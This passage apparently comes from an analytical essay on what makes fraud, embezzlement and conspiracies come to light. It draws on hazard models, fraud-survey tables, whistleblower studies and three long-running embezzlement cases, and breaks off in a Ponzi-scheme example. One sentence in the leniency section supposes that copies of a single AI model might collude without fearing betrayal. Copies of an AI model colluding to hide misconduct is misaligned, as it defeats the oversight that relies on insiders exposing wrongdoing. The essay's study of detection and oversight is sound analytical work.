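Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012), in *Insider Threat Study*, found signs that thieves who steal more slowly go undetected for longer. They analysed 80 fraud cases from US Secret Service files, mostly at banks and other financial firms, 67 of them committed by insiders. Frauds that lasted 32 months or more caused an average loss of $479,000, compared with $382,750 for shorter ones. The long frauds must therefore have taken much less per month, and Cummings and colleagues suggest that this may have drawn less attention. One accountant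 took a little over $100,000 in six years, or about $1,400 a month.

Totals that differ so little are roughly what a scaling exponent near 1 would produce, but the way cases reached the files could produce the same pattern. Nearly all the cases ended in a conviction, and if investigators and prosecutors pass over small losses, a short fraud enters the files only when it caused a large loss quickly. Cummings and colleagues found no "definitive correlation" between duration and damage, and they warn that their method of selecting cases makes it hard to generalise.

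Their figures on rank are more useful than ACFE's for separating authority from scale. Managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average and non-managers' 18. Average losses were $200,105 and $112,188, or about $6,100 and $6,200 a month. Managers took money about as fast as non-managers but lasted nearly twice as long, so something about their position, rather than the size of their thefts, seems to have protected them. Accountants also don't fit the idea that people who steal quickly are caught early. Among non-managers, they lasted longest, at 41 months, and caused the most damage, at about $11,500 a month.

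The study also counted individual thefts. One fraud involved 756 over 47 months, while the other frauds that lasted 32 months or more averaged 58. If each theft had carried an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance of committing 756 without being caught would have been about one in 2,000. This is the most extreme case in the sample, but it suggests that the risk per theft was far below 1% for at least some thieves.

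Estimating a hazard properly requires following each fraud from one period to the next. In *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation*, Black, Nilsson and colleagues (2018) followed 191 American accounting frauds that began between 1982 and 2006. They took the first and last misstated quarter of each fraud from Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement documents, then estimated the hazard of the misstatements ending in each quarter. The average fraud lasted 7.5 quarters and the longest lasted 31.

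Black and colleagues found that the hazard rises as a fraud gets older, whereas ACFE's table suggests that it is flat or falling. The two results may be compatible. Black and colleagues' method allows for unobserved differences between firms, which removes at least part of the apparent decline that comes from pooling firms whose frauds are easier and harder to detect. Accounting fraud may also become harder to sustain with age, because managers must keep adding new misstatements to support the old ones. If frauds also tend to grow, the rising hazard could be an effect of scale, but it could equally come from evidence building up over time. The study also measured when the misstatements ended, which isn't always when they were discovered, since some managers may have stopped on their own.

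The study doesn't directly measure a fraud's size in dollars, but it does include the size of the company, and larger companies had slightly longer frauds. In the sixth quarter of a fraud, the hazard was 15% for a company with $43 million in assets and 12.3% for one with $2.27 billion, more than fifty times as large. Frauds that affected more parts of the accounts also tended to last longer. Going from one affected area to three lowered the quarterly hazard by 3.8 percentage points, although the evidence for this was weak once Black and colleagues allowed for how well planned the fraud seemed to be. They suggest that managers who falsify several accounts work harder to make them agree with one another, even though more affected accounts should give people more places to notice a problem.

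Scrutiny made a bigger difference than company size. At the same point in a fraud, the hazard was 6.6% a quarter if no financial analyst followed the company and 12.3% if at least one did. Frauds that misstated revenue or the cost of goods sold, which investors watch closely, also had a higher hazard, at 8.8% compared with 5.9% for frauds elsewhere in the accounts.

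## Does every extra person involved make exposure likelier?

The analysts who follow a company are bystanders, who may notice a fraud but have no part in it. An accomplice helps to carry out the fraud and knows about it from the start. Both are touchpoints, but they affect the odds of discovery differently. Accomplices know enough to expose the fraud but risk punishment if they do, whereas most bystanders know nothing worth reporting. Recruiting an accomplice also removes a bystander if the recruit would otherwise have noticed the fraud.

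### A fixed risk per person

Grimes's model of conspiracies deals only with people who are in on the secret. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, each conspirator has the same small probability p of exposing it in any given year, on purpose or by mistake. With N conspirators, the formula for independent acts gives the chance that at least one of them does so within a year:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

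Grimes then uses φ as a constant hazard, so the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

As long as p·N is small, φ is very close to p·N, and doubling the number of conspirators doubles the hazard.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had been exposed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting internet users' data through a programme called PRISM. Peter Buxtun revealed in 1972 that the US Public Health Service had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis in order to study them. Frederic Whitehurst revealed in the 1990s that the FBI's laboratory was producing unsound forensic evidence.

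| Secret | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest estimate to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, compared with only about 40 at the FBI rate.

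The model gives implausible results for very large groups. Because φ is a probability, the hazard can never exceed 1 a year, so even if everyone on Earth knew the secret, the chance of exposure would take three years to reach 95%. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes used almost the same p but counted time in weeks. He calculated that a plot involving all 886,640 employees of a list of drug companies would have a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. Counting in years gives about three years for the same plot. Using p·N as the hazard removes the limit and gives about 44 weeks.

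Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed a different mistake. His original formula multiplied the current hazard by the total time elapsed, which is right only if the number of conspirators stays constant. For 5,000 conspirators who gradually died off, the chance of exposure it gave peaked at 38% after 29 years and then fell. A cumulative probability of exposure can't fall, because an exposed secret stays exposed. The corrected formula adds up the hazard year by year. His main results assumed a constant number of conspirators, so the correction doesn't affect them.

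A more serious problem is that all three secrets came out, which Grimes concedes may make his estimate of p too high. If only 5% of secrets like PRISM came out within six years, instead of the 50% he assumed, p would be about a fourteenth of his figure. But he also counted the NSA's entire staff as conspirators, which makes p too low. If only 1,000 of the 30,000 knew, the risk per person who knew was about thirty times his figure. There is no way to tell from three cases which error is larger.

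Counting entire staffs distorts the results more when Grimes applies the model to alleged conspiracies. For a faked moon landing, he assumed that all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have had to know, and calculated a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. Hagen replies that a few hundred might have been enough. With 300 people, reaching a 95% chance would take about 2,400 years at the same p, or 42 years at the FBI's p. There are better reasons to believe in the moon landing. Hagen mentions that astronomers in the Soviet Union, who were bystanders, followed the flight and had a strong interest in exposing a fake.

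Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were not conspirators. Each worked for or with the institution involved, found out what it was doing, and objected. If so, Grimes's p is closer to the rate at which bystanders inside an institution find out what it is doing and manage to prove it, rather than the rate at which accomplices talk.

They weren't the first to speak up, either. Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees also raised the alarm. According to Hagen, little happened until Snowden produced proof. Buxtun tried several times before he succeeded, and Whitehurst wrote his superiors hundreds of letters. Grimes's model treats a single leak as enough, but in all three of his cases, earlier warnings failed to stop anything.

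### When employees can report the boss

*Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) uses similar arithmetic to explain why large employers rarely help their staff evade income tax. A firm and its employees could agree to under-report wages and share the tax they save. But any employee might reveal the true payroll after a quarrel with the boss, out of guilt or by mistake. In the paper's model, each employee does so with the same small probability ε, so the chance of exposure grows with the number of employees, as it does with the number of conspirators in Grimes's model.

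Suppose a firm caught evading must pay the missing tax plus a fine of θ times that tax. Each dollar evaded saves the firm a dollar but has an expected cost of (1 + θ) dollars times the chance of exposure, so evasion pays only if that chance is below 1/(1 + θ). If the fine is 20% of the tax and ε is 1%, evasion pays for firms with up to 178 employees. If the fine equals the tax, the limit is 68 employees. Even a modest fine therefore deters a large enough firm, and the government needs to audit only when somebody talks.

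Rewards for informers can lower the limit much further. Suppose the government pays an informer a fraction δ of the money it recovers. An employee whose share of the concealed income is less than δ then does better by informing. Among N employees, at least one must have a share of 1/N or less, so the agreement can't hold once N exceeds 1/δ. The US Internal Revenue Service pays informers 15–30% in large cases. In this model, a reward of 15% would break up any group of more than six.

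Kleven and colleagues acknowledge that real informers may lose their jobs or fall out with coworkers, so the limit is probably higher in practice. In their model, if employees know only about their own wages, evasion can survive in a large firm, but only among a group no bigger than a small firm that could sustain evasion. They suggest that this is why large companies evade tax mainly through illegal tax shelters, which only a few key accountants understand. As in Grimes's model, the risk of exposure depends on how many people know, and the size of the workforce is a poor measure of that number.

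Some of the evidence comes from randomised tax audits, which have an advantage over most data on fraud because firms do not enter the data by arousing suspicion. In 2007, Danish tax inspectors audited 1,650 firms as part of a large experiment with such audits. Evasion fell steeply as the number of employees rose. The auditors will have missed some evasion, especially in small informal businesses, which would make the true gap between small and large firms even wider.

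But the Danish figures show how much firms evade, not how soon they are caught. Large firms may be more honest because their employees could report them, or because they need accurate records to operate, which an inspector can read. Records do seem to matter. In the United States, people evade tax on 56% of income when other parties report little or none of it to the government, and on less than 5% when other parties report a substantial amount.

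### Accomplices in the fraud survey

If accomplices made frauds much easier to discover, frauds with more perpetrators should end sooner. ACFE's 2026 survey shows no sign of that.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median duration | Median loss | Middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | 12 months | $55,000 | $12,000–$250,000 |
| Two | 18% | 12 months | $125,000 | $35,000–$580,000 |
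| Three or more | 31% | 12 months | $324,000 | $65,000–$1,600,000 |

If each perpetrator added the same constant hazard of detection and there were no other sources of hazard, the median time to detection should fall from 12 months for one perpetrator to 6 for two and 4 for three. If half of a lone perpetrator's hazard came from sources that don't depend on the number of perpetrators, the median should still fall to 8 months for two and 6 for three. The examiners' rounding could hide a difference of a month or two, but not a halving.

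The most likely explanation is that accomplices also disable checks. Many employers require one person to request a payment and another to approve it. If the two work together, the approver will no longer object to the payment, though they might reveal the scheme. Suppose a lone thief has a 5% chance of being caught each month, and two percentage points of that come from the approver. If the approver joins in and has a 2% chance per month of giving the scheme away, the total is still 5%, but the thieves can now take much more. ACFE also suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can bypass controls more easily.

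Outside accomplices may do the same. Customers and vendors are an important source of tips, and a customer who is taking part in the fraud is unlikely to supply one. The median loss was $372,000 when a customer took part and $240,000 when a vendor did, compared with $200,000 when the accomplice was another employee. But the type of fraud may account for some of the difference. Bribery, for example, needs at least two people and tends to involve larger sums than theft from a till.

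Selection effects may also hide a real risk from involving more people. The survey counts only people who agreed to take part in a fraud. If a bookkeeper asks a colleague to help with a fraud and the colleague goes straight to the owner, the colleague doesn't count as a second perpetrator, and there may never be a fraud to report. Frauds that last longer also give perpetrators more time to recruit, so a long duration can lead to a large group as well as result from one. And if lone thieves are more likely to escape discovery, the survey understates how long their frauds last.

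However, the survey's bias towards large cases has the opposite effect. At the typical rates, a group of three or more takes $55,000 in two months, while a lone thief needs a year. The survey is therefore more likely to miss short frauds by lone thieves than short frauds by groups. This should make groups look as though they are caught sooner, but in the survey they don't.

The survey can't rule out that an extra accomplice raises the risk of detection, but it gives an employer little reason to count on accomplices to expose a fraud.

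### Rewarding the first to confess

Few frauds come to light because the culprit confesses. In ACFE's breakdown of losses by method of detection, confessions account for 16 of 1,044 cases. Competition authorities try to encourage cartel members to confess by offering leniency. In the United States and the European Union, the first member to report a cartel can escape fines entirely, while those who come forward later get a smaller reduction at best.

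Leniency makes members' decisions depend on one another, whereas Grimes's model treats them as independent. Each member now has to worry that another will confess first, and that worry grows with the number of members. In an invented example, each member has a 1% chance a year of confessing for every other member who might get there first. With two members, each has a 1% chance, and the hazard for the cartel is about 2% a year. With six, each has a 5% chance and the hazard is about 30%, so tripling the membership raises the hazard fifteenfold. An incentive to confess first could therefore make the hazard grow faster than the number of accomplices. The effect depends on members having separate interests and fearing one another, which may not be true of copies of a single AI model.

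The lifespans of real cartels are an uncertain test of this idea. A cartel can end because a member secretly undercuts the agreed price, which is also more likely with more members, and outsiders may never find out. If larger cartels have shorter lives, the reason could therefore be cheating among members rather than a greater risk of exposure. Members may also confess in return for leniency only when they expect the authorities to catch them anyway, in which case leniency speeds up a discovery that would have happened without it.

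### People who might notice

Bystanders expose more frauds than confessions do. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey. Of those tips, 55% came from employees (about 24% of all frauds in the survey), 21% from customers (about 9%) and 11% from vendors (about 5%). Another 14% were anonymous. ACFE doesn't separate bystanders' tips from accomplices' tips, so an accomplice who turned in a partner would count as an employee, customer or vendor.

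A bystander can expose a fraud only if they notice it, report it, and reach someone who acts on the report. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 20 of whom work closely enough with the stolen money to notice the theft. If each of the 20 has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, and managers act on half of the reports, the hazard from employees is about 50% a year. That hazard would double if managers acted on every report, but it wouldn't change if the firm hired another 1,000 people who never see the accounts.

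Colleagues can often see warning signs of fraud. In 84% of ACFE's cases, the perpetrator showed at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means (39%). Some of these signs surely became obvious only in hindsight, and plenty of honest people spend heavily. Even so, the high figure suggests that many frauds continued because nobody recognised what the signs meant or reported them, rather than because there were no signs.

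Formal reporting channels seem to help expose fraud sooner. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a channel, with a median loss of $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at those without one. Organisations that set up these channels probably have better controls in general, so the channels may explain only part of the difference. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, which is risky because managers make up about four in ten perpetrators.

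Tips are also fairly slow. Frauds detected through a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with 7 for those caught by automated transaction monitoring and 6 for surveillance. But monitoring uncovers far fewer frauds than tips do, and a colleague may notice something that no check was designed to catch.

### Who exposes fraud at large companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The researchers started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and excluded several kinds, including those against small companies, those that were dismissed and those settled for under $3 million. They then searched the news coverage of each remaining case, about 800 articles on average, to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. For the energy company Enron,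 they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

| Who exposed it | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

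Others, including short sellers (who profit when a share price falls), exposed most of the remaining cases. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%. They suggest that journalists concentrate on the biggest scandals because exposing an obscure irregularity at an unknown company wouldn't make them famous.

The employees' share is below the 24% implied by ACFE's figures, even though large companies have far more employees who might notice something. This may be partly because a company can deal with an employee's tip privately, in which case the fraud never leads to a lawsuit and isn't included in the study. Dyck and colleagues warn that their study misses frauds caught early as well as those never caught. But their results, along with Black and colleagues' finding that accounting frauds lasted slightly longer at larger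 companies, count against the idea that every extra employee adds the same risk of exposure.

People's knowledge and incentives seem to matter more than their number. Dyck and colleagues found that someone with inside information was 15 percentage points more likely to be the one to expose a fraud than someone relying on public information. The difference disappeared when they gave more weight to larger cases, perhaps because outsiders are willing to investigate harder when more is at stake.

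Financial rewards clearly make employees more likely to expose fraud. In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the US government, and a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. Successful claimants in the study received an average of $46.7 million each. The gap between healthcare and other industries remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for other differences between industries, and it fits Kleven and colleagues' prediction that rewards make secrets harder to keep.

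A change in professional duties may have had a similar effect. Auditors' share of the cases rose from 6% to 24% after a new auditing standard in 2002 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that new legal protection for whistleblowers made a difference.

Without a reward, employees have good reason to stay silent. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. Among those who did, 82% said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. Many told reporters they would keep quiet if they had the choice again.

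## Why do some embezzlements last for decades?

Some very long thefts lasted partly because colleagues kept quiet, but auditors, managers and banks also had chances to notice. Three American cases are well documented because investigators reconstructed the accounts afterwards. In each, one trusted employee stole more than $30 million.

| Thief | Employer | Total | Years | Average per year | What exposed the theft |
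|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rita Crundwell | City of Dixon, Illinois | $53 million | 21 | $2.5 million | A colleague standing in for her |
| Harriette Walters | District of Columbia tax office | $48 million | 18 | $2.7 million | A bank's questions about one cheque |
| Sujata Sachdeva | Koss Corporation | $34 million | 12 | $2.8 million | A call from a credit card company |

The averages are similar, but none of the three took money at a steady rate.

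### Rita Crundwell

As comptroller of Dixon, a small city in northern Illinois, Rita Crundwell controlled both its bank accounts and its books. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012), she admitted stealing more than $53 million. The Las Vegas Sun dates the thefts from 1991 to her arrest in April 2012. She therefore took about $208,000 a month on average, 22 times the typical rate in ACFE's survey. According to prosecutors, she took less than $200,000 in 1991 and more than $5 million in 2008.

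Dixon's mayor, council and outside auditors could all have asked where the money was going, and so could anyone who knew Rita Crundwell's salary. Shaw Local's *Biden commutes prison sentence of Rita Crundwell, former comptroller who embezzled $53M* (2024) lists the champion horses, $2 million tour bus, furs and several homes she bought while the city struggled to pay for its infrastructure. Living beyond one's means is the most common warning sign in ACFE's survey, and Crundwell did so for years in full view of the town.

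Crundwell's theft came to light because she went on a long holiday. In the autumn of 2011, the city clerk, who was filling in for her, asked the bank for the city's statements and found an account she didn't recognise. The mayor went to the FBI that October. Crundwell kept stealing while investigators built a case, until agents arrested her six months later. At her average rate, she would have taken another $1.25 million in that time.

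The clerk found the account because she was doing Crundwell's job for a few weeks. The theft's growth doesn't seem to have led to its discovery, though the large sums may have made the account harder to explain away. A stand-in who asked for the same statements in 1995 might have found it 16 years earlier.

### Harriette Walters

Walters joined the District of Columbia's tax office in 1981 and rose to manage the unit that handled property tax refunds. Between 1989 and 2007 she issued 236 false refund cheques. In *A Property Tax Scam*, Wells and McFadden (2010) use court documents to list what she took each year.

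| Years | Average taken per year |
|---|---|
| 1989–1993 | $98,000 |
| 1994–1998 | $745,000 |
| 1999–2003 | $3.2 million |
| 2004–2007 | $7.0 million |

The growth was uneven. She took only $4,700 in 1992, and her annual take fell from $1.4 million in 1995 to $243,000 in 1996. But in 2004, her peak year, she took $8.6 million, 272 times as much as in 1989, which is average growth of about 45% a year. In the first ten years, through 1998, she took $4.2 million, only 9% of the total. Few people outside Washington would have heard of her if someone had stopped her then.

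These figures are hard to reconcile with a risk of detection that rises in proportion to the amount stolen. If Walters had a 1% chance of discovery in 1989, when she took about $32,000, and the hazard then grew in proportion to the amount she stole each year, her chance of reaching $48 million would have been about one in four million. She was chosen as an example because she lasted so long, but even among a million such thieves, probably none would have reached that total. Either her risk in 1989 was far below 1%, or it grew much more slowly than her thefts did.

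Many people were in a position to notice Walters's fraud. The law firm WilmerHale spent a year investigating it for the District's council, and the Washington Examiner's *Probe* summarises the findings. In the peak years, her false refunds made up more than a third of the city's tax refund dollars. She gave co-workers cheques worth about $1.2 million. WilmerHale could not establish that any of them knew the refunds were false, but it found that rumours about her never reached senior managers, and it described a "culture of silence".

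The Washington Examiner's *Incompetence, inattention in D.C* (2008), an opinion column on the same inquiry, lists others who failed to discover the theft: senior managers, three independent audit firms, the council's finance committee, the city auditor and the inspector general. One of Walters's direct supervisors had said she no longer wanted to sign off on refunds. Ten accomplices, mostly relatives and friends, also knew something, but none went to the police.

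*Case Study*, a textbook chapter on the fraud, points out that the District's annual budget had no line for property tax refunds. Officials therefore had no expected figure to compare with the refunds actually paid. Such a comparison should have exposed a theft that made up a third of the total. The value of commercial property in the District also more than doubled between 1999 and 2006, which provided an innocent explanation for rising refunds. But the amount Walters stole rose nearly sixfold over the same period, so higher property values could have explained only part of the increase.

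*Case Study* calls the tax office's internal controls "reasonably strong" and adds that Walters oversaw them. WilmerHale found the controls virtually nonexistent. These descriptions may not differ much in practice, because controls that Walters administered would have done little to restrain her.

The events that ended the scheme began in late 2006, when Bank of America's investigators noticed that an employee, who was an accomplice, was depositing more cash than he earned in a year. He confessed in February 2007 to taking $145,000 from the accounts of Walters's niece, and the bank fired him, but the theft from the city continued. In June the niece took a $410,000 refund cheque to a different bank, SunTrust. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Niece of Leader in D.C. Property Tax Refund Fraud Scheme Sentenced* (2009), an employee there called the lawyer named on the cheque, who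 said that neither the niece nor her supposed company was a client. SunTrust held the money and, after the niece's own lawyer threatened to sue, went to the FBI, which told the city.

The theft probably ended because scrutiny increased, rather than because its scale did. The niece had previously deposited false refund cheques for as much as $450,000, and Walters was taking less by 2007 than she had in 2004. The main change in 2007 was that the niece had to use a bank where nobody was helping her, and a cheque for $410,000 may well have looked odd to a bank that didn't know her.

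The case is also a good example of correlated detection. When the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal and local law enforcement officials announce arrests and raids* (2007) came out that November, investigators knew of about 42 false cheques worth $16 million. They later found nearly 200 more cheques and another $32 million. By contrast, Bank of America had discovered its employee's misconduct nine months earlier without uncovering the fraud behind it.

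### Sujata Sachdeva

Sachdeva was vice-president of finance at Koss Corporation, a Milwaukee company that makes stereo headphones. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, in its *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2010), put her thefts at more than $2.7 million from September 1997 to June 2004. For later years, the table combines the company's early estimates with its revised figures for 2008 onwards. Koss's financial year ends in June.

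| Period | Taken | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| September 1997 – June 2004 | $2.7 million | $33,000 |
| Financial year 2005 | $2.2 million | $183,000 |
| 2006 | $2.2 million | $186,000 |
| 2007 | $3.2 million | $263,000 |
| 2008 | $5.1 million | $425,000 |
| 2009 | $8.5 million | $708,000 |
| July – December 2009 | $10.3 million | $1.8 million |

By the end she was taking about 55 times as much per month as in the early years. The amount she took grew by an average of 40% a year between 2005 and 2009, close to Walters's rate.

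Michael Koss, who was both chief executive and chief financial officer, was the person best placed to notice. The SEC's *Complaint* (2011) against him and the company alleged that he didn't adequately review the accounts he certified, or verify that anyone was regularly comparing the books with the bank statements. He had twice put off replacing the company's accounting software, which was nearly 30 years old and kept no record of who had made each entry. Outside auditors examined the accounts every year. Two other employees in the accounting department were in on the scheme.

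Koss's falling profits did give him one important clue. Reported pre-tax profit dropped by about $5.5 million, from $8.3 million in 2007 to $2.9 million in 2009. The amount Sachdeva stole each year rose by $5.3 million over the same period, nearly enough to account for the whole decline. But 2009 was a recession year, so falling profits at a headphone maker would not have been surprising.

Koss Corporation reported that on 18 December 2009, American Express's security staff phoned its chief executive to tell him that money from company accounts was paying Sachdeva's personal card bills. That call ended the theft. Of the three cases, this is the one in which growth most plausibly led to discovery. In October 2009 alone, 17 transfers worth $1.5 million went towards her card, and two of them together came to more than $1 million. Bills that large would naturally draw a card company's attention.

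Even so, the warning came from outside the company, after Sachdeva had stolen $34 million over more than twelve years. By then she had also begun drawing on the company's line of credit and had run up $5.8 million of debt. Koss's entire market value was less than $40 million, so it couldn't have survived many more half-years in which she took $10 million, even if nobody had discovered the theft.

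### Money and records in the same hands

All three thieves controlled both the money and the records that should have shown it was missing. According to the SEC, Sachdeva could sign cheques, approve transfers, review the comparison of the books with the bank statements, and maintain the ledger. Walters approved refunds and ran the controls on them, and Crundwell managed Dixon's accounts until someone else briefly took over.

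This arrangement weakens any link between scale and discovery. In the formula from earlier, the part of the hazard that depends on scale is k·rᵇ. If only the thief and people who trust her examine the records, k is close to zero, and this part stays small even when the take grows by a factor of 50 or 270. The discoveries came from people looking at records the thief did not control: bank statements that a clerk requested for herself, a cheque at an unfamiliar bank, and a card company's own payment data.

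The thefts also started small. That fits the "slippery slope" that Cheynel and colleagues described, in which people who get away with a little become confident enough to take more. Because the thefts started small, a check in the early years would have prevented most of the harm, even if large thefts were no easier to detect than small ones.

However, three cases chosen because they lasted so long can't show how common such thefts are, or that their shared features caused them to last. Examiners blamed a third of the frauds in ACFE's survey mainly on a lack of internal controls, another 19% on someone overriding the controls, and 18% on a lack of management review. Since the median fraud lasted 12 months, many frauds in poorly controlled organisations must have ended quickly. Testing whether weak scrutiny makes thefts last longer requires comparing organisations with stronger and weaker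 controls.

### Which controls go with shorter frauds?

ACFE asked examiners which of 18 anti-fraud controls the victim had in place when the fraud occurred. The table gives the median duration of frauds with and without eight of these controls.

| Control | With | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | 8 months | 12 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 9 months | 16 months |
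| Management review | 10 months | 18 months |
| Internal audit department | 12 months | 18 months |
| Code of conduct | 12 months | 18 months |
| External audit of financial statements | 12 months | 15 months |
| Employee support programmes | 12 months | 12 months |

Surprise audits are associated with half the median duration. If the hazard of detection is constant over time, that means it doubles, from about 4.3% to 8.7% a month. If the hazard were proportional to the monthly take (an exponent of 1 and no baseline), a thief would have to double the take to raise the hazard by as much.

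The controls with the largest differences (surprise audits, data monitoring and management reviews) all have someone other than the thief examine the records. Mandatory holidays do too, and would probably have helped in Dixon, but only 27% of the victims in the survey required staff to rotate jobs or take holidays. External audits of financial statements were far more common, at 83%, but were associated with a difference of only three months, and they failed to uncover the thefts from Koss.

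These are only associations, so they don't establish how much each control shortens frauds. For example, frauds were a third shorter at organisations with a code of conduct, even though a code doesn't involve checking the accounts. Those organisations probably also tend to have other controls that shorten frauds. All 18 controls overlap in this way, so the differences in duration can't be added together, and each is probably larger than the effect of the control on its own.

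Differences between large and small organisations could also explain some of the pattern. Just over half of the victims with at least 100 employees used surprise audits, compared with 16% of smaller ones. But size can't be the whole explanation. Employee support programmes are also much more common in larger organisations (73% compared with 23%), yet frauds lasted just as long at organisations that had them as at those that didn't. If being large were enough to shorten frauds, organisations with support programmes should have had shorter ones too.

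Selection effects could raise or lower the median duration of the frauds a company detects. A company with good monitoring may catch brief thefts that would never be discovered elsewhere, which would lower its median even if the monitoring did nothing to shorten long frauds. Or it may find frauds that began before the monitoring did, which would raise its median. Controls may also discourage the more cautious employees from stealing, leaving a different set of thieves in the data.

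### How each method's frauds differ

The survey also gives the median duration of frauds by how they first came to light.

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation (comparing two sets of records) | 8 months |
| Tip, internal audit, management review, document examination or accident | 12 months |
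| Confession | 14 months |
| External audit | 18 months |
| Notification by the police | 24 months |

ACFE's figures do not quite support its conclusion that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, such as waiting to hear from the police. Suppose that every fraud has a 6% chance each month of being discovered through monitoring and a 2% chance of being discovered by the police. The combined hazard is 8% a month, so the average fraud lasts 12.5 months. That average is the same whether monitoring or the police find the fraud, because both are at work throughout and a fraud's age doesn't affect which finds it first. Monitoring would uncover three times as many frauds as the police, but on average it would find them no sooner.

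The gap between 6 and 24 months must therefore have another cause. Most plausibly, the methods find frauds in different places. Monitoring catches frauds in organisations that monitor, which probably have other scrutiny too. The police mostly report frauds that the victim's own checks had missed, as happened to the District of Columbia. Some methods may also take time to work, such as an annual external audit. Either way, the 24 months reflects how little the organisation was doing to detect the fraud before the police called, not how slow the police are.

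### An experiment in Denmark

Separating the effect of scrutiny from the effects of whatever tends to accompany it requires assigning scrutiny at random. The Danish tax authority did this in the experiment that included the audits of firms described earlier. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) reports the results for individual taxpayers, from a sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning them that it would or might audit their next return.

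The audits found that people hid well under 1% of the income that an employer, a bank or another third party also reported to the authority, but roughly 40% of the income that no third party reported. As in the audits of firms, the taxpayers were selected at random, which makes these rates more trustworthy than most figures on fraud. The true gap is probably wider, because the auditors missed some evasion.

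However, the type of income was not randomly assigned. Wages usually come with a third-party report and business profits usually don't, and people who run businesses may differ from employees in other ways. The random audits and letters give stronger evidence of cause and effect. People who had been audited or had received a warning declared more self-reported income the next year. Neither had any effect on income that third parties reported, presumably because there was hardly any evasion to correct.

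The experiment measured how much people cheated when they expected scrutiny, not how long it took to discover them, so it can't confirm that surprise audits halve the duration of embezzlement. But it shows that scrutiny can change behaviour when everything else is equal, and the contrast between the types of income fits the three embezzlements well. A Danish employee can't alter her employer's report of her wages, whereas Sachdeva and Walters had a great deal of control over the records that other people relied on.

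### Scrutiny and size as predictors

ACFE's data allow another test of whether the amount stolen determines when a fraud comes to light. Half of the frauds had cost less than $104,000 when they were discovered. If every stolen dollar carried the same risk of discovery, regardless of who stole it or where they worked, each further $104,000 stolen would expose half of the remaining frauds. Only about one in 800 would then reach $1 million, but 20% did.

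Examiners' habit of submitting their largest cases can't easily explain this, because it also raises the median. The risk of detection per dollar stolen must either vary enormously from one fraud to another or fall as a theft grows. Differences in scrutiny are an obvious reason it would vary, but the thief's rank and the type of fraud also matter.

Scrutiny therefore predicts how long a fraud lasts better than size does. Frauds lasted about half as long at organisations with surprise audits, while the survey shows no clear tendency for frauds with a higher monthly take to end sooner. Among the accounting frauds that Black and colleagues followed, attention from financial analysts also made a bigger difference to the hazard than company size did. However, the evidence on scrutiny is mostly correlational, and the evidence on size comes from grouped figures that could hide a moderate effect.

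Larger thefts can still be easier to detect when someone independent is measuring them. American Express could see how much company money was paying Sachdeva's bills, and a budget for refunds might have exposed Walters once her thefts reached a third of the total. Neither organisation noticed the thefts growing enormously, because nobody inside was comparing the amounts with a record the thief didn't control.

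## What brings Ponzi schemes to an end?

A Ponzi scheme can't run indefinitely, even if nobody notices the fraud, because every deposit creates a debt that grows. An unnoticed embezzler, by contrast, can keep stealing for as long as the employer has money. Some Ponzi schemes end in detection, when an outsider discovers the fraud while the scheme can still pay its investors. Others run out of money, which counts as insolvency rather than detection, even though investors learn the truth when their payments stop.

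### Why the money runs out

Suppose a promoter promises 25% a year and invests nothing. Investors put in $1 million at the start, and new investors put in another $1 million on each anniversary. On each anniversary, existing investors withdraw a fifth of the balance shown on their statements.

After a year, the first $1 million has become $1.25 million on paper. Investors withdraw $250,000, and new deposits bring the total on their statements to $2 million. A year later they withdraw $500,000, and withdrawals keep rising by $250,000 a year.

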